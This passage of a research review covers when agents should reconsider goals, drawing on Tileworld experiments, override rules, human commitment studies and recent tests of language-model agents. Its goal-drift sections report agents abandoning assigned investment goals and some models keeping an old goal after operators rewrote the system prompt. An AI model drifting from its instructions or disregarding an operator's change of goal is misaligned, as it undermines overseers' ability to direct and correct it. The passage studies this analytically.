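The agent doesn't see new holes appear, so it uses the average rate to estimate how many have appeared since it last deliberated. The test therefore works like a timer that depends on how far the agent still has to go. Suppose the average distance is fixed at 10 and one new hole appears at every step. An agent that starts eight steps from its hole will deliberate after two steps, because it is then six steps away and 10/2 is 5. An agent that starts six steps away will never deliberate on the way. If a new hole appears only every fourth step, the agent will go straight to any hole within twelve steps.

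The rule thus makes the agent more committed when its world changes slowly and when it is close to finishing, in line with the earlier arguments about progress and changing information. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge that they give the agent the rates at which holes appear and disappear, and they assume these rates never change. They call these assumptions demanding and propose that a later agent learn the rates itself.

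Cariani doubts that either side of the comparison estimates desirability well. The agent's position and the number of new holes both matter, but so do the values of the holes and how close the new ones are. The test would give the same result for ten worthless holes as for ten valuable ones. And if the agent's aim changed from collecting points to reaching a total quickly, the designer would need to compare different quantities.

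Cariani's deeper objection is that nothing in this test deserves to be called metareasoning. The agent compares two features of its surroundings, and describing this as comparing the value of thinking with the value of acting adds little. In a looser sense, metareasoning covers anything that starts or stops thinking, but then every rule for reconsideration counts. Cariani prefers Bratman's idea that people usually reconsider or fail to reconsider out of habit, without reflecting on whether to. Doing either is rational if it comes from a habit that is reasonable for the person to have, given the habit's usual consequences.

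This objection weakens the description of the agent more than the method. Designers can reason about the value of thought beforehand and give the agent a simple test that approximates the answer. They can use the equation for *V*(*d*) to choose between tests, even if the agent never evaluates it. If the agent chose its own policy, the regress of thinking about whether to think could return. Parsons and colleagues mention a possible "tower of meta-controllers", in which a higher level of deliberation adjusts the policy of the level below. A fixed habit is a reasonable top level for such a tower.

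### Reading one dimension at a time

Cariani wants a rule that programmers could implement easily, that isn't tied to one task, and that takes almost no computation. He proposes that the agent look at the factors that determine an option's desirability instead of at desirability itself. In Tileworld these include a hole's score and its distance. Some of these factors are "known determinants", which the agent can read off or estimate reliably at almost no cost. An incompatible option triggers the override if it is much better than the current one on at least one known determinant:

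*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current) > *τ*ᵢ for some *i*

Each determinant *d*ᵢ has its own threshold *τ*ᵢ. The agent compares a new option only with the one it has already chosen for the same question. For example, it compares a new hole with the hole it is heading for. If it hasn't chosen one yet, it leaves the new option to ordinary deliberation.

Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which score is the only determinant. If distance were also a determinant, the agent would notice the hole worth 5 that opened beside it. For an agent that has to reach a total, Cariani suggests adding progress towards that total as a determinant.

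Factors that the agent can't easily detect don't affect the override. Cariani considers a Tileworld in which the agent can see a hole's score only from nearby. The score of a distant hole still matters to the agent, but can't lead it to reconsider. He thinks this is right, because an agent that did difficult research just to decide whether to deliberate would lose the benefit of having settled intentions.

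The determinants don't have to play any part in how the agent deliberates. An agent might have a complicated utility function and a rough model of that function that it uses only for the override. Cariani takes this idea from explainable artificial intelligence, where a second program gives people an approximate account of how an opaque one reaches its results.

To test the proposal, suppose the courier has just set out for the depot, a three-hour trip that pays 90. It reconsiders if another order pays at least 40 more or takes at least two hours less. When it reconsiders, it compares the two orders by pay per hour, which is 30 for the depot trip.

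| Rival order | Pay | Hours | Pay per hour | Threshold on pay only | Thresholds on pay and time | Choice after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long haul | 140 | 7 | 20 | Reconsider | Reconsider | Depot |
| Express parcel | 80 | 1 | 80 | Ignore | Reconsider | Express parcel |
| Two-hour load | 120 | 2 | 60 | Ignore | Ignore | Two-hour load |
| Small errand | 10 | ½ | 20 | Ignore | Reconsider | Depot |

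Adding a threshold on time lets the courier find the express parcel, which the threshold on pay alone would have missed. But the courier now also stops for the small errand and every other short job in town. It still misses the two-hour load, which would double its hourly earnings but meets neither threshold.

Both problems can get worse as the number of determinants grows. If an option's desirability is the sum of ten factors, an option can fall just short of the threshold on each, and so be better by almost ten thresholds in total, without triggering the override. False alarms also become more likely, since an unattractive option with an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold on each determinant has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but makes the courier miss more good orders.

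The courier's designers could easily fix this by making pay per hour a determinant and having the courier reconsider if another order pays at least 15 an hour more. It can divide pay by hours almost instantly, and it would then handle all four orders correctly. Cariani's account allows this, since a determinant can be any factor that the agent can estimate with little effort. But the improvement comes from choosing the right determinant, and he doesn't explain how to choose it or where to set the threshold. His complaint that Schut and Wooldridge picked two quantities out of many therefore partly applies to his own rule. He provides a general form for an override and a good reason to restrict it to information that takes almost no effort to get. He hasn't tested the rule in simulations, and calls for others to compare it with the alternatives.

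### Warning signs in the current goal

An agent may also have reason to reconsider its current goal when that goal is going badly, even if nothing better has turned up. Parsons and colleagues describe a simulated robot called Milou that has to collect potato crisps from two production lines, in rooms A and B, and take them to a laboratory. One part of its control system handles navigation and another decides where to go next. Ten times a second, the navigation system calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how far Milou has achieved its current goal, and the other measures how adequate its plan is for achieving it. Milou reconsiders its goal when the first number rises or the second falls.

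Milou sets out for room A and finds the main door closed. The adequacy of its plan drops to 0, and the navigation system finds another route through a cluttered corridor, with an adequacy of 0.2. Milou reconsiders and goes to room B first. When it comes back, the main door to A is still closed and adequacy drops again. Milou reconsiders, finds no other option, and takes the corridor.

The two numbers turn Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal into matters of degree. Their agent drops a goal when it believes it has achieved it or can't achieve it, while Milou starts to reconsider its goal when success merely looks closer or less likely. Parsons and colleagues also built in a short delay, so that Milou doesn't reconsider its goal at every closed door before the navigation system has had a chance to find another route.

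Unlike the courier, Milou notices trouble with its current goal but can't recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offers a shortcut. Cariani's rule could respond to both, because an alternative can pass the threshold either when the current option gets worse or when the alternative gets better. This works only if the agent has an alternative in view. If the depot closes when no other order is available, the courier has nothing to compare with its current order, and needs a rule like Milou's or a single-minded agent's to make it stop.

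### A rule for human decision-makers

Edvardsson Björnberg's rule also starts from problems with the current goal, but it is meant for people. A person has a prima facie reason to reconsider a goal if their beliefs change about whether it is achievable or desirable. That reason justifies reconsidering the goal unless something counts against it. Whether they have sufficient reason to revise the goal also depends on pragmatic, moral and symbolic factors, which can outweigh the prima facie reason.

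A government might aim to cut emissions by at least 70% by 2050, a target that appears in one of Edvardsson Björnberg's notes. The goal would look less achievable if new studies suggested that the government could manage only 60%, and less desirable if the cuts harmed poor households more than expected. Even then, the government might have reason to keep the target. Companies may have invested because of it (a pragmatic factor), the government may have promised it to other countries (a moral one), and abandoning it might suggest that the country no longer takes climate change seriously (a symbolic one).

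Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent has to give up a goal that it believes it can never achieve. Edvardsson Björnberg instead says that a goal seems to need modification if people can neither achieve it nor approach it to a meaningful degree. Under her rule, a country that believes it can never eliminate road deaths could therefore keep that goal, provided that it can get much closer to it.

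Edvardsson Björnberg notes that a goal can become less desirable because the decision-maker takes on new values and her old ones come to matter less to her, even if she doesn't decide that they were wrong. For example, someone who becomes a parent may lose interest in a promotion but still think it was worth wanting.

The rule also depends on how well founded the new beliefs are. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that experts can disagree even when each has good grounds, and that it is not always clear who counts as an expert. She also raises the possibility that the stakes should affect how much evidence a person needs to be justified in believing that a goal is unachievable. This would depart from the strict view that beliefs should rest only on evidence. Someone who holds the strict view can get much the same result by forming a belief on the evidence alone and then requiring greater confidence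 before giving up an important goal.

Setting goals at several levels can limit how much has to be revised when beliefs change. Edvardsson Björnberg mentions a suggestion by Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn that a government could set its emissions targets for 2025 and 2035 one after the other, as sub-goals of its 2050 target. It could then use what it had learned by 2025 to set the 2035 target without reopening the one for 2050.

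Edvardsson Björnberg's rule has no thresholds. Because she treats reconsidering a goal and revising it as the same thing, the rule also leaves unclear when decision-makers should consider the pragmatic, moral and symbolic factors. If they have to weigh all of these before they may reconsider, they will already have done most of the reconsidering. Cariani found the same problem with an override based on overall desirability. The rule is easier to follow if a well-founded change of belief is enough to reopen the question, and the other factors count when decision-makers decide whether to change the goal.

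## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers have tested several of these rules in simulated worlds, where they can run the same agent thousands of times and change one condition at a time. They usually use Tileworld, the grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes. Holes appear and vanish while the agent is moving, so it may set off for a distant hole and find it gone. The experimenter sets how quickly the world changes, how long the agent takes to plan, and how committed it is to its current plan. Pollack, who developed Tileworld with Marc Ringuette, deliberately gave up realism in exchange for control.

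When an agent replans in Tileworld, it usually also chooses again which hole to head for. The results therefore apply to goals as well as plans, if filling a particular hole counts as a goal. The agent's ultimate aim, a high score, never changes.

### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published the best-known Tileworld experiments in 1991. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, a bold agent that replanned only at the end of its plan, and an agent that replanned after every four steps. They also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed. The bold agent did best when planning took a long time. The cautious agent matched the bold agent only when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

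Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the bold agent's advantage. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole ten steps away, keeps choosing the same hole, and stands still while it plans. The time it needs, counted in steps, is:

| When the agent plans | Plans made | Total time if planning takes 1 step | Total time if planning takes 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Before every fourth step | 3 | 13 | 22 |
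| Only at the start | 1 | 11 | 14 |

If holes vanish at random after 100 steps on average, and planning takes four steps, the hole will still be there 87% of the time when the bold agent arrives and 61% of the time when the cautious agent does. The cautious agent benefits from its nine extra rounds of planning only if it finds a better hole in one of them.

Cautious agents did better in fast-changing worlds mostly because they noticed when a hole had gone. The experiments are often summed up as showing that boldness suits slow worlds and caution suits fast ones, which is misleading because the bold agent in the basic comparison kept walking towards holes that no longer existed. In the ten-step example, ignoring planning time, such an agent wastes only about half a step on average if holes last 100 steps, but 3.7 steps if they last ten. When Kinny and Georgeff let the bold agent replan as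 soon as its target vanished, it did better than the cautious agent at every rate of change.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried an agent that replanned whenever a new hole appeared. Except at high rates of change, it did worse than an agent that ignored all changes. A vanished target always makes the rest of the trip pointless, but most new holes are probably no better than the one the agent is already heading for, so they are less often worth replanning for.

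### The effect of the rate of change

Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in which the agent had little to think about. Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer one. Her agent had to watch its fuel and visit a filling station, and it could also score by building stockpiles of tiles in particular places. It scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned fuel faster. Because there were more kinds of goal, and better and worse ways to reach each one, careful thought was more likely to raise the agent's score.

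Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. More committed agents tended to score higher, and the most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed agent at every rate of change.

The gap between the two agents was widest at intermediate rates. At a rate of 20 on Pollack's scale, the *t* statistic for the difference was 7.0. (This statistic compares the size of a difference with the scatter in the scores, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.) It was only 1.1 at the slowest rate, 1, and 0.7 at the fastest, 60, so there may be no difference at either extreme.

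In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent was sometimes lucky enough to complete every task, whatever its policy. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so neither could do much better than the other.

Pollack explains the peak in the middle by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, more options arrive and the agent has less time to deal with each, so it saves more by ignoring most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity is a more serious loss. The saving grows faster than the loss at first, but the loss later catches up. Pollack expects the same pattern elsewhere, with a peak that depends on how long thinking takes and how much a missed opportunity matters.

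She also found that making an agent more committed stopped helping above a certain level, and making it less committed stopped hurting below another. A designer therefore doesn't have to find the exact best setting. The finding also fits the modest gap between her two extreme agents, since even the least committed agent eventually finished things.

### Agents that choose when to reconsider

A fixed policy can suit only the conditions its designer expected. Schut and Wooldridge tested their adaptive agent against a bold agent and a cautious one. The adaptive agent compares its distance from the intended hole with an estimate based on how many new holes have appeared. They used a grid 20 squares wide and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps, with planning taking 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

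When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both rivals at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, and the cautious one took the lead at a rate of about 28 on a scale that ran to 80. That lead is weak evidence for caution in fast worlds, because the bold agent here never replanned on its way to a hole, even if the hole had vanished. Kinny and Georgeff's original bold agent had the same handicap. The cautious agent could check its target any number of times without losing time.

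The cautious agent's effectiveness fell most as planning became slower. When planning took as long as four steps, it stopped to plan for that long after every step. The adaptive agent's advantage over the bold one shrank until the two were about equally effective. Schut and Wooldridge nevertheless conclude that the adaptive agent was better, because it made far fewer moves to get its score. Making fewer moves would matter for a robot that uses fuel or wears out its wheels, but the number of moves did not affect the score in this experiment.

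The adaptive agent became less committed when planning took longer. An agent that weighs the benefit of thinking against the time it takes would be expected to become more committed. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent has reason to look again sooner. That effect is real, but the test they gave the agent counts new holes and leaves out the time the next round of planning will take. This may be why the agent lost its lead over the bold one just when planning became slow. An adaptive rule can therefore perform better than any fixed one and still respond to a change in conditions in the wrong direction.

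An agent can also fail to reconsider a decision because it doesn't connect that decision with a change in the facts it was based on. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes this problem in TacAir-Soar, a program that flies virtual military aircraft in a combat simulator. Its knowledge covers more than 450 subtasks, which can be nested more than ten deep. To intercept enemy aircraft when deadly force is allowed, for instance, the agent first counts the relevant planes on each side. It attacks offensively if its side has at least as many as the enemy, and defensively if it is outnumbered.

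Counting takes some work, because the agent has to remember which planes it has seen and leave out those that aren't fighting, so it stores the result. If an enemy plane then flees and the numbers become equal, the stored count is wrong, but the agent's memory doesn't automatically remove it. The agent continues a defensive attack that its own knowledge no longer supports, while friendly aircraft may be relying on it to attack. Its goal of intercepting the enemy is still sound, but the way it is pursuing that goal is outdated.

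A programmer could write a rule that discards the count whenever a plane leaves, but would have to foresee every such connection between hundreds of subtasks. Wray and Laird prefer to build the connection into the agent's memory. The agent can store each subtask with the higher-level facts that led it to start the subtask, and abandon the subtask when one of those facts no longer holds. They report that one mechanism that does this, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, was efficient in their tests. Such an agent doesn't need a timer or a comparison with every new option. It can keep a subtask until one of the facts behind it stops being true, much as the improved bold agent kept its target until the hole vanished.

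### How often language-model agents should replan

Many recent agents are built around a language model, a program trained to predict text. The model issues commands, receives the results as text, and repeats this until the task is done. The agent's goal is usually stated in a sentence or two of the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the text. At each step the model works from this prompt and the record of what has happened since, which together make up its context. The agent pursues the goal only as long as those sentences keep influencing what the model writes.

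A popular method called ReAct has the model reason before every action, which makes it a cautious agent. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good idea. They used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in two simulated worlds. One was a graph that the agent had to explore while seeing only the part nearby. The other was Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, where the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. Some agents never wrote a plan, while others wrote one at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

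In both worlds, agents did best when they planned at intermediate intervals. Planning at every step used the most computation but gave worse results. Paglieri and colleagues found the same general pattern with another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a text-based game, though the best interval varied.

Both main worlds waited while the agent planned, so no hole could vanish and no enemy could approach in the meantime. The usual explanation for why constant replanning hurts, that the world moves on while the agent thinks, therefore can't account for the result. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that each new plan brings a risk of instability. They write the total cost of planning as

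*C*_plan = *C*_tokens + *C*_latency + *C*_noise

The first term is the computation needed to write the plan, and the second is the time it takes, which was close to zero here. The third represents the damage done by erratic changes of course:

*C*_noise = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant. If every plan were perfect, replanning would do no damage of this kind. Planning at every fourth step with an average quality of 0.5 does as much damage as planning at every step with an average quality of 0.875.

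The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and the researchers didn't measure its terms directly. They did find that the agent that planned at every step of the graph task backtracked more than any other agent, which is what dithering would look like. But they acknowledge that longer records may also have made it harder for the model to pick out the important information. The agents also had to write a plan whenever one was due, even if they had no reason to, and this might have made them change course more often than if they could have answered "carry on as before".

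When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. First it learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had replanned every two to twelve steps. Then it played the game itself and learned from its score, with a small penalty for the length of each plan. Without the first stage, a model that could choose when to plan ended up worse than one that never planned.

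After both stages, the small model scored 0.387, only slightly more than the untrained large one's 0.379, but it generated 85% less text. According to another language model's ratings, the share of plans that the small model completed rose from 16% after the first stage to 20% after the second, and the share that it dropped for good reason rose from 35% to 41%. Since both figures rose, the training seems to have made the agent better at telling which plans were worth finishing, rather than simply more stubborn or more flexible.

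The task stayed the same throughout, so these results concern changes of plan. A new plan in Crafter can include a new immediate target, such as finding iron instead of building a shelter, so some of the instability may have come from switching subgoals. The experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of changing how to reach the same subgoal. They also don't show that an agent should rarely question its overall task, since none of the agents had any reason to.

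### Thinking in place of acting

An agent can also plan at length and do very little. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in 4,018 attempts by 19 language models to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified collection. An agent can reason about what the code probably does, or it can run the code and find out. Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying too much on such reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback.

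The researchers looked for three patterns of overthinking in records of agents attempting tasks. In "analysis paralysis", the agent produces increasingly elaborate plans and carries out little of them. In "rogue actions", it issues a chain of commands at once, each of which depends on the one before having worked. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because of what it expects to happen, without checking. A language model read each record and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Its scores for 20 records agreed well with those of four human experts.

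Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer faults. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before they answer, had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as those of other models. The correlation alone is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure, because a hard problem could make a model think longer and also make it more likely to fail.

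A second result partly answers this objection. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 model twice on each problem at low reasoning effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, whereas picking an attempt at random would have left the average at 21.0%. Because both attempts were at the same problem, its difficulty can't explain why the one with less overthinking was right more often. Still, a model might start to overthink because an attempt is already going badly, in which case the score would be a useful warning sign but overthinking wouldn't be the cause of the failure.

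The same experiment shows that more reasoning can help. With one attempt per fault, o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low. The high setting cost $1,400 for the whole set, compared with $400 for the low one. Two attempts per fault on the low setting cost $800 and did nearly as well as one on the high setting, and three attempts fixed 30.3%. The study therefore supports thinking less per attempt and checking more when the budget is limited, but not a general rule that agents should think less.

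The overthinking score is also a poor measure of how committed an agent is. An agent in analysis paralysis resembles a very cautious one, since it keeps returning to its plans. An agent that issues ten dependent commands without waiting for a result is bolder than any agent in Tileworld. Both get high scores because they neglect what is happening around them. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how agents carry out plans for a fixed goal. Premature disengagement is the exception, because the agent gives up the goal itself. A courier with this failing would turn back because of a road closure it had only imagined. It would be following the rule that an agent should drop an impossible goal, but without having checked that the goal was impossible.

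Cuadron and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their figures are not a reliable guide to how often later models overthink.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

Other experiments test directly whether a language-model agent keeps its goal. "Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over a long run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having agents manage investments for an imaginary firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one of these aims, so an agent's purchases showed which one it was pursuing.

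The drift score compares two runs of the same agent. If the agent invests 80% of its available budget in line with its goal when nothing disturbs it, and 60% in the test, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the maximum is 1.

In one test, the agent received news and emails that favoured a conflicting goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that competitors were earning more, or that a pension fund needed higher returns. No message told it to change its goal. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted from it over 30 simulated quarters. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

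Some of this drift may not have been a mistake. A human manager told to maximise profits might reasonably take account of a warning that the firm was contaminating groundwater. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further than the two smaller ones under the plain prompt. The firmer instruction also made a larger relative difference to them. They may have treated the plain prompt as leaving room for other concerns. The score measures only how far an agent has moved from its instructions, so it doesn't show whether the move was wrong.

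In a second test, the system prompt told the agent that its real goal was to cut emissions but that it should first pursue profit, for instance until the fund was worth $5 billion. The agent then had to notice that it had reached this point, return to its real goal and sell its high-emission shares. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers measured drift over the ten quarters after it.

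The agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 of its runs. But it often failed to sell the wrong ones in the hardest version, which had the longest temporary phase and messages in favour of profit (its score for failing to sell was 0.72). The other models were also generally worse at selling than at buying. When the researchers asked agents at the end what goal they were following, the answers largely matched their behaviour. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two goals.

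These agents departed from the goal their instructions ranked highest because they kept pursuing a temporary goal after they had achieved it. A rule that only made them persist in whatever they were doing would have made this worse.

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Distance from the instructions doesn't seem to matter much. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared.
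- A larger collection of shares doesn't explain the drift either. When they erased the record of the temporary phase but left the agent with all its shares, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase.
- Imitation of the record is the most likely cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, agents were more likely to go on producing nonsense the more of it they had seen. The models most prone to this also tended to drift more, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant.

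If imitation is the main cause, goal drift is closer to habit than to a change of mind. The agent buys more profitable shares because it sees a long record of itself buying them, not because it has weighed the two goals and chosen profit. Erasing the record then helps because it removes the pattern the agent was copying. It would not be expected to restore a goal that the agent had reconsidered and rejected.

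### Goal drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiments with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. They gave the agents a firm and explicit prompt and changed the way they measured drift. Their score depends on the shares an agent holds at the time:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

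An agent with all its money in the right shares scores 0, and one with all of it in the wrong shares scores 1. Unlike the cumulative score of Arike and colleagues, this score returns to 0 if the agent corrects itself, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

Under pressure from news and emails, the newer models hardly drifted at all over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, still did. But the newer models did much less well when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. The system prompt still stated the original goal, and they had ten quarters to put things right. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt so that the goal was low emissions. The three tests gave quite different pictures of the same models:

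| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over a drifted run | After its own goal was changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept the goal | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Kept the goal | Usually saw the right goal but fell short of it | Adopted the new goal |
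| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept the goal | Usually drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Kept the goal | Usually saw the right goal but fell short of it | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the goal | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

"Thinking" versions reason at length before they act. This seems to have helped in several of the tests, though they didn't always recover fully.

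The most instructive results come from Qwen3-235B, which kept its goal under pressure, gave it up when it inherited a record of drift, and ignored its operator's change of goal. These results would contradict each other if stickiness were a single trait, but in all three tests the model acted consistently with the record of earlier behavior. The same tendency could protect a goal or undermine it, depending on what the agent had been doing until then.

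The last column also bears on whether an operator can correct an agent. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that kept the old goal overlooked the change or chose to disregard it. The change was easy to miss because the researchers rewrote the instructions at the top without sending a message to announce it. Deliberately ignoring a new instruction would be much more serious, but this experiment doesn't show that any model did so.

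How strongly a model favors the system prompt over later messages doesn't predict drift in general, though it may explain the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message straight after it. The two GPT models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, even though it drifted badly elsewhere. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they adopted a changed system prompt without trouble.

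Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. Agents that returned to the right goal often invested new money correctly but kept their old shares. In one comparison, two prompts differed only in whether they explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully and consistently only when the prompt included this instruction. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with it, so ambiguity explains little of their drift.

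Drift also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent sorted patients in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue pressured it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models again followed their instructions, and far more of them recovered after taking over a run that had already drifted than in the investment simulation. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably in the version with continued pressure. The researchers think sorting a queue may be easier than rearranging investments, though the runs also differed in length and the models may have had their own leanings about insurance and need. They used only five runs per condition, compared with ten in the investment simulation.

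Both simulations give the agent two goals and make it fairly clear which one the instructions favour. Real tasks are often less clear, and an agent may have good reason to ask whether its instructions still fit the situation. Neither study tests whether a model can distinguish a good reason to reconsider its goal from mere pressure to abandon it. Kinny and Georgeff could give their bold agent this ability with a single rule, because a vanished hole is easy to recognise.

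## How people hold on to the goals they choose

Kinny and Georgeff could set their agents to be "bold" or "cautious", but researchers who study people have to put them in situations where switching goals would earn more or take less effort, and count how many stay. People stay more often than they would if they chose by calculating the rewards, sometimes even when they have put no work into the goal.

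### Keeping a goal before working on it

In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) had 56 adults choose which of two groups of story characters to help, such as a family of hungry kittens or a family of lost ones. Helping meant doing a dull task, which was longer for one family than for the other (twenty mouse clicks instead of five, for example). Some participants saw both tasks before choosing, and they took the longer one in an average of 1.14 out of four stories. The others chose a family first, then learned that it needed the longer task and that they could switch. They kept the longer task in an average of 2.89 stories. Their odds of taking on the longer task were 27 times as high, though this estimate is very rough (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 134). In a version for 42 children aged four to six, who had to copy easier or harder drawings, the averages were 2.81 for those who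 chose a family first and 1.14 for those who saw both tasks first, with an odds ratio of 12.8.

Sunk costs can't explain this, because nobody had done any work yet. But ordinary preferences might explain much of it. Suppose a participant cares enough about the lost kittens to click fifteen extra times for them. If she chooses first, she always does the longer task, because the experimenters always attach it to her favourite. If she sees the tasks first, her favourite needs the longer one only about half the time. Preferences alone could make the average for those who choose first up to twice the other group's, or 2.28 stories out of four. Choosing may then account only for the rise from 2.28 to 2.89, and with fewer than thirty adults in each group, a difference that small could be chance.

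In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) largely avoided this problem by making the two goals interchangeable. Fifty students steered a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, in as few steps as possible. They knew the figure had a 10% chance of drifting to a nearby square at each step. In the last of ten rounds, the researchers controlled the drift. As soon as a player's step revealed which restaurant she was heading for, the program pushed the figure one square the other way. If both restaurants had been eight steps away, hers was now nine away and the other was seven.

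Thirty-five of the fifty players (70%) still went to their original restaurant. A model that maximises expected reward did so in none of its fifty runs. The association between who was playing (a person or the model) and whether they stayed with the original restaurant had a Cramér's φ of 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying took only two extra steps, however, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a large loss to keep a goal. In a further experiment, players reached a crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short one kept both within reach. Cheng and colleagues report that people tended to avoid the second path.

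### More time to think, and other people nearby

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, ran the restaurant game under several conditions:

| Condition | Players | Kept the original restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no pause | 50 | 70% |
| Alone, two-second pause after each drift | 20 | 30% |
| Alone, five-second pause after each drift | 20 | 30% |
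| Another person sitting behind the player | 50 | 86% |
| A second player in the same game | 50 | 88% |

The pauses more than halved the share of players who stayed (φ = 0.37). The natural explanation is that two seconds gave players enough time to compare the distances again. But the screen also went blank during the pause, which may have broken the rhythm of their key presses. The groups with a pause were small, because the researchers were still collecting data.

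The presence of other people had a smaller effect. The increase was statistically significant with a second player (φ = 0.22) and borderline with an observer (φ = 0.19, *p* = 0.054). Neither had any stake in what the player did. Players thought the observer was there to help with computer problems, and the second player's figure couldn't get in their way. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports three later experiments that again found stronger commitment in front of others. An observer made people commit sooner, while a second player made them commit later.

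Reliable goals are useful when other people plan around them, but nobody was planning around the players' goals. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people learn commitment by dealing with others and carry it over to tasks they do alone. The results fit that idea, though the players may simply have wanted to avoid looking indecisive.

### News about one's own goal and about others

The restaurant game tests a single choice, while *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) followed people through a longer pursuit. Thirty participants filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. On each turn they saw how much of each they could add, and they earned £0.25 when a net was full. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched lost everything in it. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped,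 so it was sometimes worth starting again.

The researchers compared each choice with that of a model that simulated many possible futures and picked whichever seafood would fill the net fastest on average. The model accounted for the catch a participant would lose by switching, but every participant still stayed with their current seafood more often than the model would have. This bias grew as the net filled.

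Switching could become worthwhile if the offer for the participant's own seafood collapsed or the offer for another kind soared. Both kinds of news had less influence on people's choices as their nets filled, but news about the alternatives lost more of its influence. The difference was moderate (Cohen's *d* = 0.63, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). Late in a trip, a courier with the same bias would still notice a traffic jam on its own route but would hardly notice a better order nearby.

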